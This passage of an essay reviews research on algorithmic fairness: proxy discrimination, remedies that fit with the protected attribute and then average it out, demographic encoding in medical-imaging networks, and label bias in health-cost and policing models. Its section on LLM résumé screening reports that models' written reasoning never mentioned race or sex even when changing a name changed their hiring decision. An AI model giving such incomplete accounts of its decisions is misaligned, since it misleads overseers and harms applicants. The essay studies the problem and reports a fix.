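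In Žliobaitė's example, deleting ethnicity reduces the difference between the groups' average recommendations by more than half, from 760 in the employers' records to 333. The 333 includes 73 that arises because the model gives education too much weight. The example supports her conclusion that deleting the attribute is "likely to amplify discrimination" only in this limited sense.

### Using the attribute to fit but not to predict

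In 2011, the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a way to remove the extra weight that features pick up when the protected attribute is left out. The modeller first fits the model with the attribute included, so that each feature receives only its own weight, and then makes predictions using the same value of the attribute for everyone, such as the population average. Žliobaitė recommends the same procedure. In her example, the first step recovers the employers' true formula, and the second replaces the immigrants' deduction of 500 with a deduction of 250 for everyone, which gives 750 + 100 × education.

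Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, developed this into a proposal for American courts and added a second version, which fits the model to white people only and applies it to everyone. The following table compares the options on the salary data. *Unprejudiced pay* is what employers would pay if they treated immigrants like natives, and the last column is the root-mean-square error against recorded pay:

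| Model | Average for immigrants | Average for natives | Gap, against recorded pay | Gap, against unprejudiced pay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity included | 900 | 1,660 | 0 | −500 | 0 |
| Ethnicity deleted | 1,114 | 1,446 | +427 | −73 | 231 |
| Ethnicity fitted, then set to the average | 1,150 | 1,410 | +500 | 0 | 250 |
| Fitted to natives only | 1,400 | 1,660 | +500 | 0 | 354 |
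| Ethnicity and education deleted | 1,280 | 1,280 | +760 | +260 | 494 |

The model that copies the prejudice has no group error gap when its predictions are compared with recorded pay, while the remedy has a larger gap than simple deletion. If the comparison is with unprejudiced pay instead, the remedy has no gap and copying the prejudice gives the largest one. The group error gap alone can't show which comparison is right. Hardt and colleagues call a measure *oblivious* if it depends only on predictions, outcomes and group membership, as the group error gap does. They prove that no oblivious measure can distinguish certain situations that people would judge differently. The salary data would look the same if immigrants earned 500 less because of some unrecorded difference in their work rather than prejudice.

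The remedy is also less accurate than deleting the attribute. It increases the average squared error by d² × p(1 − p) × r², where p is the protected group's share of the population. In the salary example, this raises the typical error from 231 to 250. The error increases most when the proxies are strong, which is also when the remedy makes the most difference. Fitting the model only to natives gives a larger typical error because it sets everyone's salary at the natives' rate, 250 more than the other version of the remedy. Adding a constant does not change how the model ranks people, so the choice between these two versions affects salaries but not which applicants are in the top ten.

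If the group effect is real, the remedy may do harm because it leaves the whole gap of −d in place. Inker and colleagues in effect applied the remedy when they dropped the race term from the older kidney equation. This left the same gap as refitting the equation without race, which suggests that creatinine, age and sex predict race so weakly that the refitted coefficients could pick up almost none of the race effect.

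Yang and Dobbie tested both remedies on data from New York City's pretrial system, where judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. They report that nearly all commonly used algorithms disadvantage Black defendants through substantial proxy effects, even though the algorithms exclude race. Compared with these algorithms, both remedies substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained. Neither remedy can correct a feature that itself records discrimination, such as an arrest history that reflects biased policing.

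The remedy is also hard to apply when modellers have no data on the protected attribute. Many American lenders do not collect data on race, and Cheng and colleagues note that federal rules forbid some from doing so. Lenders could estimate race from names and addresses, but the noise in those estimates would carry over into the fitted weights.

### Whether to restrict proxies

Yang and Dobbie argue that the simplest policy, banning every feature correlated with a protected attribute, fails because nearly all inputs are correlated with race. In the salary example, such a ban would remove education, and the model would then recommend 1,280 for everyone (last row of the table), although employers would reward the difference in education even without prejudice.

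Banning only the obvious proxies can leave important ones in use. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit-pricing variables predicted race better than postcodes did. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination*, consider such bans ineffective and propose allowing firms to use only factors that a regulator has approved. They also suggest sometimes requiring firms to collect more data. This could help because a model that includes the real cause of a difference is less likely to rely on a proxy for it.

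Prince and Schwarcz are concerned with neutral features that are useful partly because they track group membership. For a linear model, an auditor can measure that part by fitting the model with and without the protected attribute and comparing the weights. In the salary example, the weight on education is 128 without ethnicity and 100 with it, so 28 of the 128 comes from education standing in for ethnicity. Barocas and Selbst write that there is "no obvious way" to decide how much correlation should worry us. But correlation seems to be the wrong thing to measure, since a feature can be strongly correlated with race and still have the same weight when race is added to the model. Comparing weights does not answer their objection to accurate proxies, though, because a feature whose weight stays the same can still exclude most of a group.

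Another approach is to remove the group information from the features. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, do this even when nobody has recorded the attribute. They estimate each person's group from the proxies, subtract the part of every feature that the estimate explains, and fit the model to the remainder. On standard datasets they report much smaller group differences with a modest loss of accuracy. But the method also removes legitimate differences. Applied to the salary data with ethnicity known, it would give an immigrant with 4 years of education the same recommendation as a native with 6.6, because each has the average for their group.

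Swisher's 2026 essay *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* proposes limiting how much a decision reveals about a person's group, rather than restricting the model's inputs. It measures this with *mutual information*, which for two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no decision ranges from 0 bits (the decision reveals nothing about the group) to 1 bit (it reveals the group exactly). If a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, the mutual information is 0.278 bits. Swisher suggests a ceiling of, for example, 0.1 bits, above which the law would presume discrimination unless the company could justify its system.

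An advantage of this test is that a plaintiff would not need to identify the feature responsible among hundreds. But mutual information is zero exactly when the decision rates are the same in every group, so the test detects unequal decisions whatever their cause. The first lender's correct curve had no group error gap, but with a cut-off of $500 the lender would refuse 90 per cent of protected borrowers and 55 per cent of the others. The mutual information is 0.1001 bits, just above the ceiling. Swisher does not offer the measure as a general definition of fairness, and the lender could try to rebut the presumption, but it would still have to defend a model that does not use debt as a substitute for race.

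Some economists, including Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, argue by contrast that firms should be free to use any feature that improves prediction, provided that they disclose their algorithms and training data to a regulator for auditing. Society can then pursue equality by changing decision rules, such as the cut-off for a loan, without making the predictions worse. The second lender's model, which lacked data on unemployment, supports part of this argument, because banning debt as a proxy would have increased the error for the protected group.

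Their proposal depends on audits that can detect prejudice in the labels, and comparing predictions with those same labels cannot reveal it. It also depends on disclosure, which companies resist. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued the software company Workday after employers using its screening platform rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. Swisher reports that in May 2026 the court declined to give him Workday's bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had curated it, although he may still obtain the underlying data. Law firms now advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction.

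As of late 2026, neither American nor EU law bans proxies as such. In the United States, employment law forbids decisions made because of race or sex and also lets people challenge a neutral practice that has a *disparate impact*, meaning it disproportionately harms a protected group. An employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and Barocas and Selbst think an accurate model of a job-related trait may well pass this test. In housing, the federal government proposed in January 2026 to abolish its disparate-impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts. EU law prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The EU's AI Act also provides for assessments of high-risk systems before they reach the market. It lets their developers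 process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which could make it easier to use a remedy like Yang and Dobbie's.

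## Whether neural networks should be stopped from encoding group membership

The rules for proxies discussed so far require a list of the model's features. But a neural network that processes X-rays or job applications learns its own features. It turns the input into a *representation*, often hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes its prediction from them. These numbers can reveal a person's sex or race even if nobody trained the network to recognise either. Some researchers see this as a source of unfairness and try to remove the information, while others argue that removing it can make predictions less fair.

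### Reading group membership out of a network

To test whether a trained network encodes group membership, researchers freeze the network and record its representation of each image. They then train a second model, called a *probe* and usually simpler, to predict the group from the representation alone. They score the probe by its *AUROC*, which Ceccon and colleagues also used to measure proxy strength. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

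Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, recovered demographic information from networks that detect disease in chest X-rays, skin images and eye images. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, used probes to predict patients' sex with an AUROC of 0.98 from networks trained only to detect oedema, or fluid in the lungs.

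A low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a weak probe may miss information that a better one would find. After one attempt to erase sex from the representation, linear probes scored close to chance, but more flexible probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.91.

Some encoding is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group, because even a perfect diagnosis then helps predict group membership. A probe given only the true diagnosis would have an AUROC of ½ plus half the difference in base rates. In the oedema test data, 20.5 per cent of the women's images and 30.9 per cent of the men's showed the disease, which gives 0.55, so the difference in base rates explains little of the 0.98. Sex also affects the anatomy visible in an X-ray, and ordinary training does little to make a network discard that information. The way hospitals take the images may contribute to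 the encoding of race. Parikh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by William Lotter in which the acquisition settings influenced how well models predicted race.

### Encoding and use

A network can encode group membership without using it. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one measuring fluid in the lungs and the other indicating the patient's sex, and the last layer gives the second a weight of zero. A probe will easily predict sex from this representation, but the network's prediction doesn't depend on the second number.

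Even a nonzero weight on sex is not necessarily a fault, since sex may improve the predictions, as race did for lung cancer. Researchers call it a *shortcut* when a network relies on a correlation that is in the data but has no clinical basis. For example, some networks have learned to recognise which hospital took a scan and to predict disease from that.

Since a probe can't distinguish these cases, *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) proposes varying how strongly a network encodes the attribute. If stronger encoding makes the groups' results more unequal without much improving the predictions, the network is probably using a shortcut.

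Yang and colleagues compared many networks trained for the same task with different settings. Networks that encoded age, sex or race more strongly also had larger differences between groups in how often they missed disease, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the cases they highlight. This supports the idea that the networks used shortcuts but does not prove it, because the settings may have affected encoding and missed diagnoses separately. Groups with different base rates can also have different rates of missed disease under a correct model, as a later section explains.

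### Why removal cannot be both effective and harmless

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, asked whether removing group information can ever improve predictions. They divide an image into disease features, which the illness causes, and group features, which group membership causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion itself and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call the data unbiased if the group features add nothing to the disease features:

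P(Y | disease features, group features) = P(Y | disease features)

They then define two aims for a method that makes the representation independent of the group:

- Removal is *effective* if an unconstrained network would have encoded group information in training and the new representation contains none.
- Removal is *harmless* if, on the test data, the new representation contains as much information about the label as the whole image does.

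The proof assumes that an unconstrained network encodes the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest. It then has three steps:

1. If removal is effective, the unconstrained network must have encoded group features. By the assumption, these features helped to predict the label in the training data.
2. If removal is harmless, the group features did not help to predict the label in the test data, since the new representation does without them.
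3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, both statements cannot be true.

As written, the proof assumes that the disease features carry no group information. This leaves out the case most relevant to Fu and colleagues, where a feature that belongs in the model also reveals the group, as debt did for the first lender. The conclusion still holds there, for a simpler reason. If removing group information lost no information about the outcome, one could still compute the best possible prediction from the new representation. That representation is independent of the group, so the best prediction would have the same distribution in both groups. But the lender's correct predictions average $1,800 for protected borrowers and $1,600 for the others, so the removal must lose information about the outcome.

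Removing the group information would create a group error gap where the correct curve has none. Any model based on the new representation must predict the same average loss for both groups, so its gap would be −$200. In general, complete removal produces a gap equal to the difference between the groups' average outcomes, with the sign reversed.

The assumption about unconstrained networks is the weakest part of the proof. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on too little data may encode group features that don't help it, in which case removing them could improve predictions by preventing overfitting. They doubt this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets, but I think it may matter more than they suggest. In one experiment by Parikh and colleagues, a method that lowered the probe's AUROC for sex from 0.98 to 0.60 lowered the network's AUROC for oedema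 only from 0.839 to 0.834. Most of what the network had encoded about sex evidently did little to help diagnosis.

Still, Jones and colleagues found no benefit from removing information about group membership when they split medical image data randomly into training and test sets. Across eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, removal left accuracy about the same or reduced it for both groups. The proof does not cover the case where a spurious link between group and disease exists in the training data but disappears when hospitals use the model.

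### Two kinds of invariance

Researchers call a representation *invariant* if it does not depend on the group, but this can mean two things. Parikh and colleagues distinguish them and show that each implies a different fairness criterion:

- Under *marginal invariance*, the representation has the same distribution in both groups. Since the prediction depends only on the representation, the groups also receive positive predictions equally often, a criterion known as *demographic parity*.
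- Under *class-conditional invariance*, the representation has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. Sick men and sick women look alike to the last layer, as do healthy men and healthy women. This implies equalised odds.

Marginal invariance is the usual aim, and it limits accuracy when base rates differ. Suppose a model gives a share q of each group a positive prediction, while the true shares are π₀ and π₁. Each group's error rate must be at least the difference between q and its true share, so

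e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − π₀| + |q − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Marginal invariance requires a network's encoding to have the same distribution in both groups. Under this constraint, if 20 per cent of one group and 62 per cent of the other have the outcome, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 42 percentage points, and all of that error can fall on one group. Real models may do considerably worse than this minimum. In one census dataset, the original base rates differed by 30 points, and the error rates under marginal invariance added up to 70 points.

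### Removing group information in practice

Parikh and colleagues tested these predictions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. Their main method, fair normalizing flows, transforms the data with adjustable strength so that the groups' representations have similar distributions. On the tabular data, they combined seven strengths with different feature sets and network sizes, and repeated everything under four base-rate conditions and three random seeds, for 1,800 runs. They ran another 60 experiments on the X-ray tasks.

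The table shows the condition they emphasise, in which they deleted half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. Each of the last three columns gives figures for the unconstrained model, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order. The *equalised-odds gap* measures how far the groups' true and false positive rates differ. The last column gives the absolute value of the group error gap, which they report as a measure of calibration.

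| Dataset and attribute | Difference in base rates | Probe AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC for the outcome | Equalised-odds gap | Group error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.02 / 0.23 / 0.15 |
| Dutch census, sex | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.44 / 0.23 |
| Community crime, race | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.55 / 0.29 |
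| Taiwan credit, sex | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 0.09 |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.24 / 0.20 |
| Oedema on X-rays, sex | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.10 / 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart on X-rays, sex | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.07 / 0.05 |

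Marginal invariance worsened results most on the Dutch data, where the task was to predict whether someone had a high-level occupation. The AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71, and the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. On Adult, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.79, and the gap rose from 0.28 to 0.40.

Under marginal invariance, the gaps in error between groups are close to the differences in base rates, as the argument about the lender predicts. Deleting positive cases from one group made the outcome depend on membership even among people with the same features, so the features were no longer group-sufficient. Yet the unconstrained models' gap was almost zero on Adult and the X-rays, where the representation revealed sex almost completely, and much larger on the Dutch data, where it revealed less. This fits the formula τ = −d(1 − r²) from the previous section, in which stronger proxies reduce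 the gap. In these cases, encoding group membership helped keep the average errors equal.

The evidence on equalised odds is less consistent than the two main examples suggest. Marginal invariance reduced the gap in three of the seven comparisons, COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. The results also depend on the cut-off for a positive prediction, which the table sets to best balance true and false positives. With a cut-off of 0.5, marginal invariance reduced the gap on Adult from 0.39 to 0.06, partly because the model then predicted few positives for anyone. Parikh and colleagues write that the harm persisted at 0.5 on both the Dutch and the crime data, but in their own figures the gap on the crime data fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Only the Dutch result holds at both cut-offs. It also doesn't depend on the deleted cases, since the gap under marginal invariance was 0.27 with the original base rates.

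Class-conditional invariance did better, with the smallest equalised-odds gap in six of the seven comparisons and a drop in AUROC of at most 0.03. The exception was the crime data, which has only 400 test records. Class-conditional invariance also still holds if base rates change, provided that sick and healthy people in each group otherwise look the same as before. But it increased the group error gap in every comparison, and it can hide medically important differences. If doctors diagnose women later, sick women will have more severe disease on average, and making the model represent sick men and women the same way removes that difference.

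### Why earlier studies found benefits

Many earlier studies reported that removing group information made models fairer. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the methods in those studies did not remove it. In *adversarial training*, one of the most popular methods, a second network is trained to predict the group, and the main network is trained to make that prediction fail. When Parikh and colleagues applied this to the oedema task, the equalised-odds gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03, but a new probe still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.95. The benefit must have come from something other than removing group information, perhaps because the training penalty discouraged overfitting.

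Their own method showed a similar pattern. At medium strength, marginal invariance reduced the equalised-odds gap for oedema to 0.02, but at the highest strength the gap was 0.05. The group error gap rose from 0.01 to 0.06 and then 0.10. They therefore recommend keeping only the group information needed for accurate and fair prediction, rather than removing all of it. An earlier 2023 version of the paper, *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, had already argued that encoding group membership is not in itself a fairness violation.

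The explanation is plausible, but they did not rerun the earlier studies to check it. They also caution that their own methods achieved only approximate invariance. On the X-rays, probes could still recover sex with an AUROC of about 0.6. The experiments cover only classification, and the artificially changed base rates may be more extreme than real ones.

### Where removal helped

The case for removing group information is strongest when a network relies on a shortcut that will stop working. Jones and colleagues simulated this in 660 training runs by corrupting the training data for one group and testing on clean data. In one version, they blurred half of that group's images of sick patients. Removing group information then improved accuracy for the affected group, but only where group membership was easy to detect from the images. Removal brought little benefit when they instead deleted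 half of the group's images of sick patients or labelled them as healthy. Where group membership was hard to detect, removal made predictions worse for both groups, probably because it also removed signs of disease.

Yang and colleagues found benefits even when models were tested at the hospital where they were trained. An ordinary network's rate of missing an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial training and a method that gives more weight to the worst-served group nearly eliminated this difference at a similar AUROC. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns information about the label rather than equal error rates. But among the study's models for recognising healthy X-rays, those with smaller differences in error rates between groups tended to have larger differences in calibration.

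They also tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that were fair at the original hospital were not reliably fair elsewhere, and in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair at the others. The networks that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at the other hospitals. This is the strongest evidence for limiting encoding, because hospitals often use models developed elsewhere. It supports choosing the network that encodes less when two are equally accurate, but it does not justify removing all demographic information.

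Less drastic methods may also work. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that image augmentation, a common technique that randomly alters the training images, made models fairer and also made race harder to detect. A developer who suspects a shortcut can try such methods and then check the errors in each group at the hospital where doctors will use the model, since a probe alone does not show whether there is anything to fix.

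### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers now use large language models to screen job applications, where a name can reveal sex or race. Unlike the medical datasets, these applications usually come with no record of how well the applicant would have done the job. Without that record, nobody can calculate the gap in error between groups or say which model is correctly specified. Researchers instead test whether a model uses the attribute by giving it two résumés that differ only in the name and checking whether its answer changes. This test doesn't measure whether either answer is correct.

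Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of fourteen models 24,024 such pairs. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended candidates with typically white names for a phone interview 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured candidates with typically Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

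*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after alignment, the training that adapts a model to human preferences. The aligned models selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. Wang and colleagues found that alignment had greatly increased all three effects. It had also changed how the one model family they examined most closely represented the groups internally.

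In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 3 per cent on average. The male and female versions also differed in their adjectives, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they explained between a third and three fifths of the difference in estimates.

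Telling a model to ignore a protected attribute does not work reliably. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women on Japanese résumés even when told to disregard name and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt described a real company. One model's preference for Black candidates then rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even when changing the name changed the decision.

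Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the representation. They averaged a model's internal numbers over texts about each group and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, u. While the model reads a résumé, they replace each list of numbers v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the groups. This sets everyone to the same value along that direction and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. It reduced the differences to below 2.5 percentage points in every test. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although a college can carry other information too.

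This seems easier to justify than removing sex from an X-ray model, because there is little reason to think the names helped the models judge applicants. A résumé may not be group-sufficient for job performance, so an accurate model could in principle treat identical résumés differently. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences about groups are accurate. But GPT-3.5 favoured white candidates and later models favoured Black ones on the same applications, so they cannot all be accurate. A company description also should not change what can be inferred from an applicant's name. Even if an inference were accurate, American law would not allow an employer to decide by race.

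However, it is uncertain how much the edit harms the models' performance. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, and the share of applicants accepted in the simple tests changed by at most 1.8 points. These results don't establish whether the edited models choose better or worse employees. Testing that would require records of how people performed after being hired.

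## When labels or features are measured differently in the groups

Employee performance records would allow a proper test of a hiring model only if supervisors rated everyone by the same standard. If they rate women lower than men for the same work, a model can reproduce the ratings perfectly and still underestimate the women. This is *label bias*, where the recorded label misstates the outcome differently in different groups. Fu and colleagues assume there is none, but their proof also holds for an inaccurate label.

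### A correct model of wrong records

Write S for the recorded label and Y for the real outcome. A correctly specified model of S has an average error of zero against S in each group. Its average error against the real outcome is therefore the average mistake in the records:

E[Ŷ − Y | A = a] = E[S − Y | A = a]

The gap on the real outcome equals the difference between the groups' average recording errors. More data or a more flexible model will not remove it, because both only bring the predictions closer to S.

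Suppose the first lender's staff record $300 too much for every protected borrower, while real losses still depend only on debt. Group membership now helps to predict the record, so it has become a relevant variable. With d = $300, the earlier formula τ = −d(1 − r²) gives the gap against the records, and the remaining d × r² enters the predictions as a real error:

| What the features reveal about membership | Gap against the records | Gap against real losses |
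|---|---|---|
| Nothing (r² = 0) | −$300 | $0 |
| As much as debt does (r² = 0.19) | −$243 | +$57 |
| Everything (r² = 1) | $0 | +$300 |

An auditor who had only the records would rank these models in exactly the wrong order. Redundant encoding also does harm here, because the better the features predict group membership, the more of the false $300 the predictions include.

### Health costs in place of health

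American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Many chose these patients using a commercial algorithm that predicted health costs, on the assumption that costs reflect need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care meant less money was spent on treating them.

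The data came from a large academic hospital, where Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Average number of active chronic conditions | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of the score | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients' care cost 12 per cent more on average than white patients', but they had 58 per cent more chronic conditions. A model that predicted costs accurately for both groups would therefore understate Black patients' needs relative to white patients'.

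The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above a cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased reduces care for black patients* reports that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias.

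The number of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, and people who see a doctor less often may have more undiagnosed illness. Black patients at this hospital had 4.3 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.9, so the real difference in health could be larger than the table suggests. Laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's diagnosis, also suggested that Black patients were in worse health. Their average level of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, was 6.4 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for white patients.

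### When a substitute label is safe

Analysts often have to use a substitute because nobody can measure the real outcome. Mhasawade and colleagues set out when they can rely on one to test a model's fairness. In their test, a model passes if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. A substitute is safe if the result of this test on the substitute is informative about the real outcome. The condition depends on which causes which:

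- If the outcome causes the label, as illness causes costs, the label must not depend on group among people with the same outcome. Equally sick Black and white patients would need to have similar costs.
- If the label causes the outcome, as high blood pressure causes strokes, the outcome must not depend on group among people with the same label. Black and white patients with equal blood pressure would need to have strokes equally often.

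Health costs fail the first condition. If a label meets it, groups that differ on the label at the same score must also differ on the real outcome. Finding no difference on the label doesn't rule one out on the outcome, because a noisy label can hide it. If the label instead causes the outcome, groups that match on the label at the same score also match on the outcome, but groups that differ on the label may not differ on the outcome.

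Mhasawade and colleagues also re-examined the health-cost case, using synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. A model without race failed the test on both labels because, at the same score, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race as an input made costs at the same score roughly equal. But it widened the difference in chronic conditions, because the model's predictions now fully reflected the lower spending on Black patients.

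The opposite happened with lung cancer screening, where removing race made the model underpredict deaths among African Americans. The cases differ because death from lung cancer is a fairly reliable label for what the model should predict, whereas spending is a poor label for how sick a patient is. Whether a model should include race therefore depends partly on how reliable its label is.

### False labels in recognisable groups

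Suppose that two equally large groups both have a 20 per cent risk of a disease, and that the disease looks the same in both groups' scans, but doctors miss a quarter of the cases in one group. If group membership can be inferred from the scans, a network trained on the doctors' diagnoses will predict an average risk of 15 per cent for that group and 20 per cent for the other. If it can't be, the network will predict an average of 17.5 per cent for both. Comparing the two groups' predictions would then show no gap, even though the network underestimates everyone's risk.

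Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested the effect of mislabelling one group's images. They used skin photographs, eye images and chest X-rays, with eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They first measured how well a network could identify the group, and the AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in eye images to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabelled a random 25 per cent of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all on the original labels.

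In the five combinations with an AUROC below 0.9, the false labels did not significantly reduce accuracy in either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as it became easier to identify, while the other group was mostly unharmed. The networks trained on false labels also encoded more information about the group when the images contained more of it, but those trained on the original labels showed no significant relation between the two.

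However, all six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays, and all five below it were skin or eye images, so some other property of X-rays could explain part of the pattern. But Ceccon and colleagues also found that deleting strong proxies within a single dataset reduced the effect of false labels. Accuracy may also understate the damage. If a quarter of a group's positive labels are false, the predicted risk of an obvious case falls from nearly 100 to about 75 per cent, which is still a positive prediction at a cut-off of 50.

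Ordinary financial data can reveal enough about group membership for a model to reproduce bias in its labels, even without the protected attribute. In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, Tenev (2024) used about two million American mortgage applications and randomly changed some approvals of Hispanic and Latino applicants to denials, doubling the group's denial rate from 9.5 to about 19 per cent. A model trained on these decisions without ethnicity, but with features such as county, income and credit score, denied 17.3 per cent of Hispanic and Latino applicants.

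Including ethnicity when fitting the model and then averaging its predictions over the ethnic groups, much as Pope and Sydnor proposed, reduced this to 13.5 per cent. Taking the more favourable of the two predictions for each applicant reduced it to 13.6 per cent. A method that penalises differences between groups reduced it to 10.9 per cent, but was worse at identifying the applicants whom lenders had refused.

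How well the remedies work also depends on how the bias arose. In a second simulation, Tenev changed approvals to denials in the neighbourhoods with the largest Hispanic populations, whatever the applicant's ethnicity. Choosing the more favourable prediction then left about two thirds of the false denials of Hispanic applicants, because the changes had affected applicants of every ethnicity in those areas. Averaging over county as well as ethnicity worked much better, but a lender would only think of this if it suspected that location was the problem.

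### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

With accurate labels, adding a relevant feature can close a gap, as cystatin C largely did for kidney function. When the labels are biased, adding a relevant feature can make predictions of the real outcome less accurate. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give a rule for when this happens. A feature should be left out if, among people who are alike on the model's other features, it is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the real outcome, or the reverse.

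Their main example is a model that predicts arrests in order to estimate the risk of reoffending. An invented case with two people shows how the signs can differ. Both people have four past arrests, but the police make an arrest for one offence in two where the first lives and for one in four where the second lives. Suppose that the average person in the data committed eight offences, and that people's future offending lies halfway between their own past and this average:

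| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 4 | 4 |
| Past offences | 8 | 16 |
| Expected future offences | 8 | 12 |
| Expected future arrests | 4 | 3 |

A model that includes neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person and so ranks them as the greater risk, although the second will probably commit more offences. A model based only on past arrests gives both the same score, which is also wrong but does not reverse their order. If the police concentrate on neighbourhoods where many Black people live, the error mainly affects Black people.

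The rule is cautious, because a feature can do harm even when both correlations have the same sign. Suppose the feature has weight c in a linear model of the label, and that its correct weight for the real outcome is c\*. It follows from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem that adding the feature changes the average squared error on the real outcome by

c(c − 2c\*) × v

where v is the feature's average variance among people who are alike on the other features. If c is positive, the feature helps only when c\* is more than half of c. A feature with no relation to the real outcome (c\* = 0) therefore makes predictions worse if it helps to predict the label. When the label differs from the outcome only by independent random noise, c equals c\*, and extra features help as usual.

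Arrest data can show how a feature relates to rearrest, but not how it relates to reoffending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 real felony arrests from one American county but had to simulate who reoffended. When they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and with the same number of past arrests, the model without location was better. When they assumed that people arrested in those areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, the model with location was better.

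They checked the rule more directly in the health-cost case. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 features, and another from the 128 left after removing past costs and demographic variables. For a programme of any given size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. It also selected more Black patients. The data were synthetic imitations of the real records, but both results are what one would expect if past costs mainly help to predict who will receive expensive care.

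### Equal noise in a feature

Mistakes in the features can also cause a gap, even if they are equally large in both groups. Suppose that the outcome depends exactly on a true feature X\*:

Y = b₀ + bX\*

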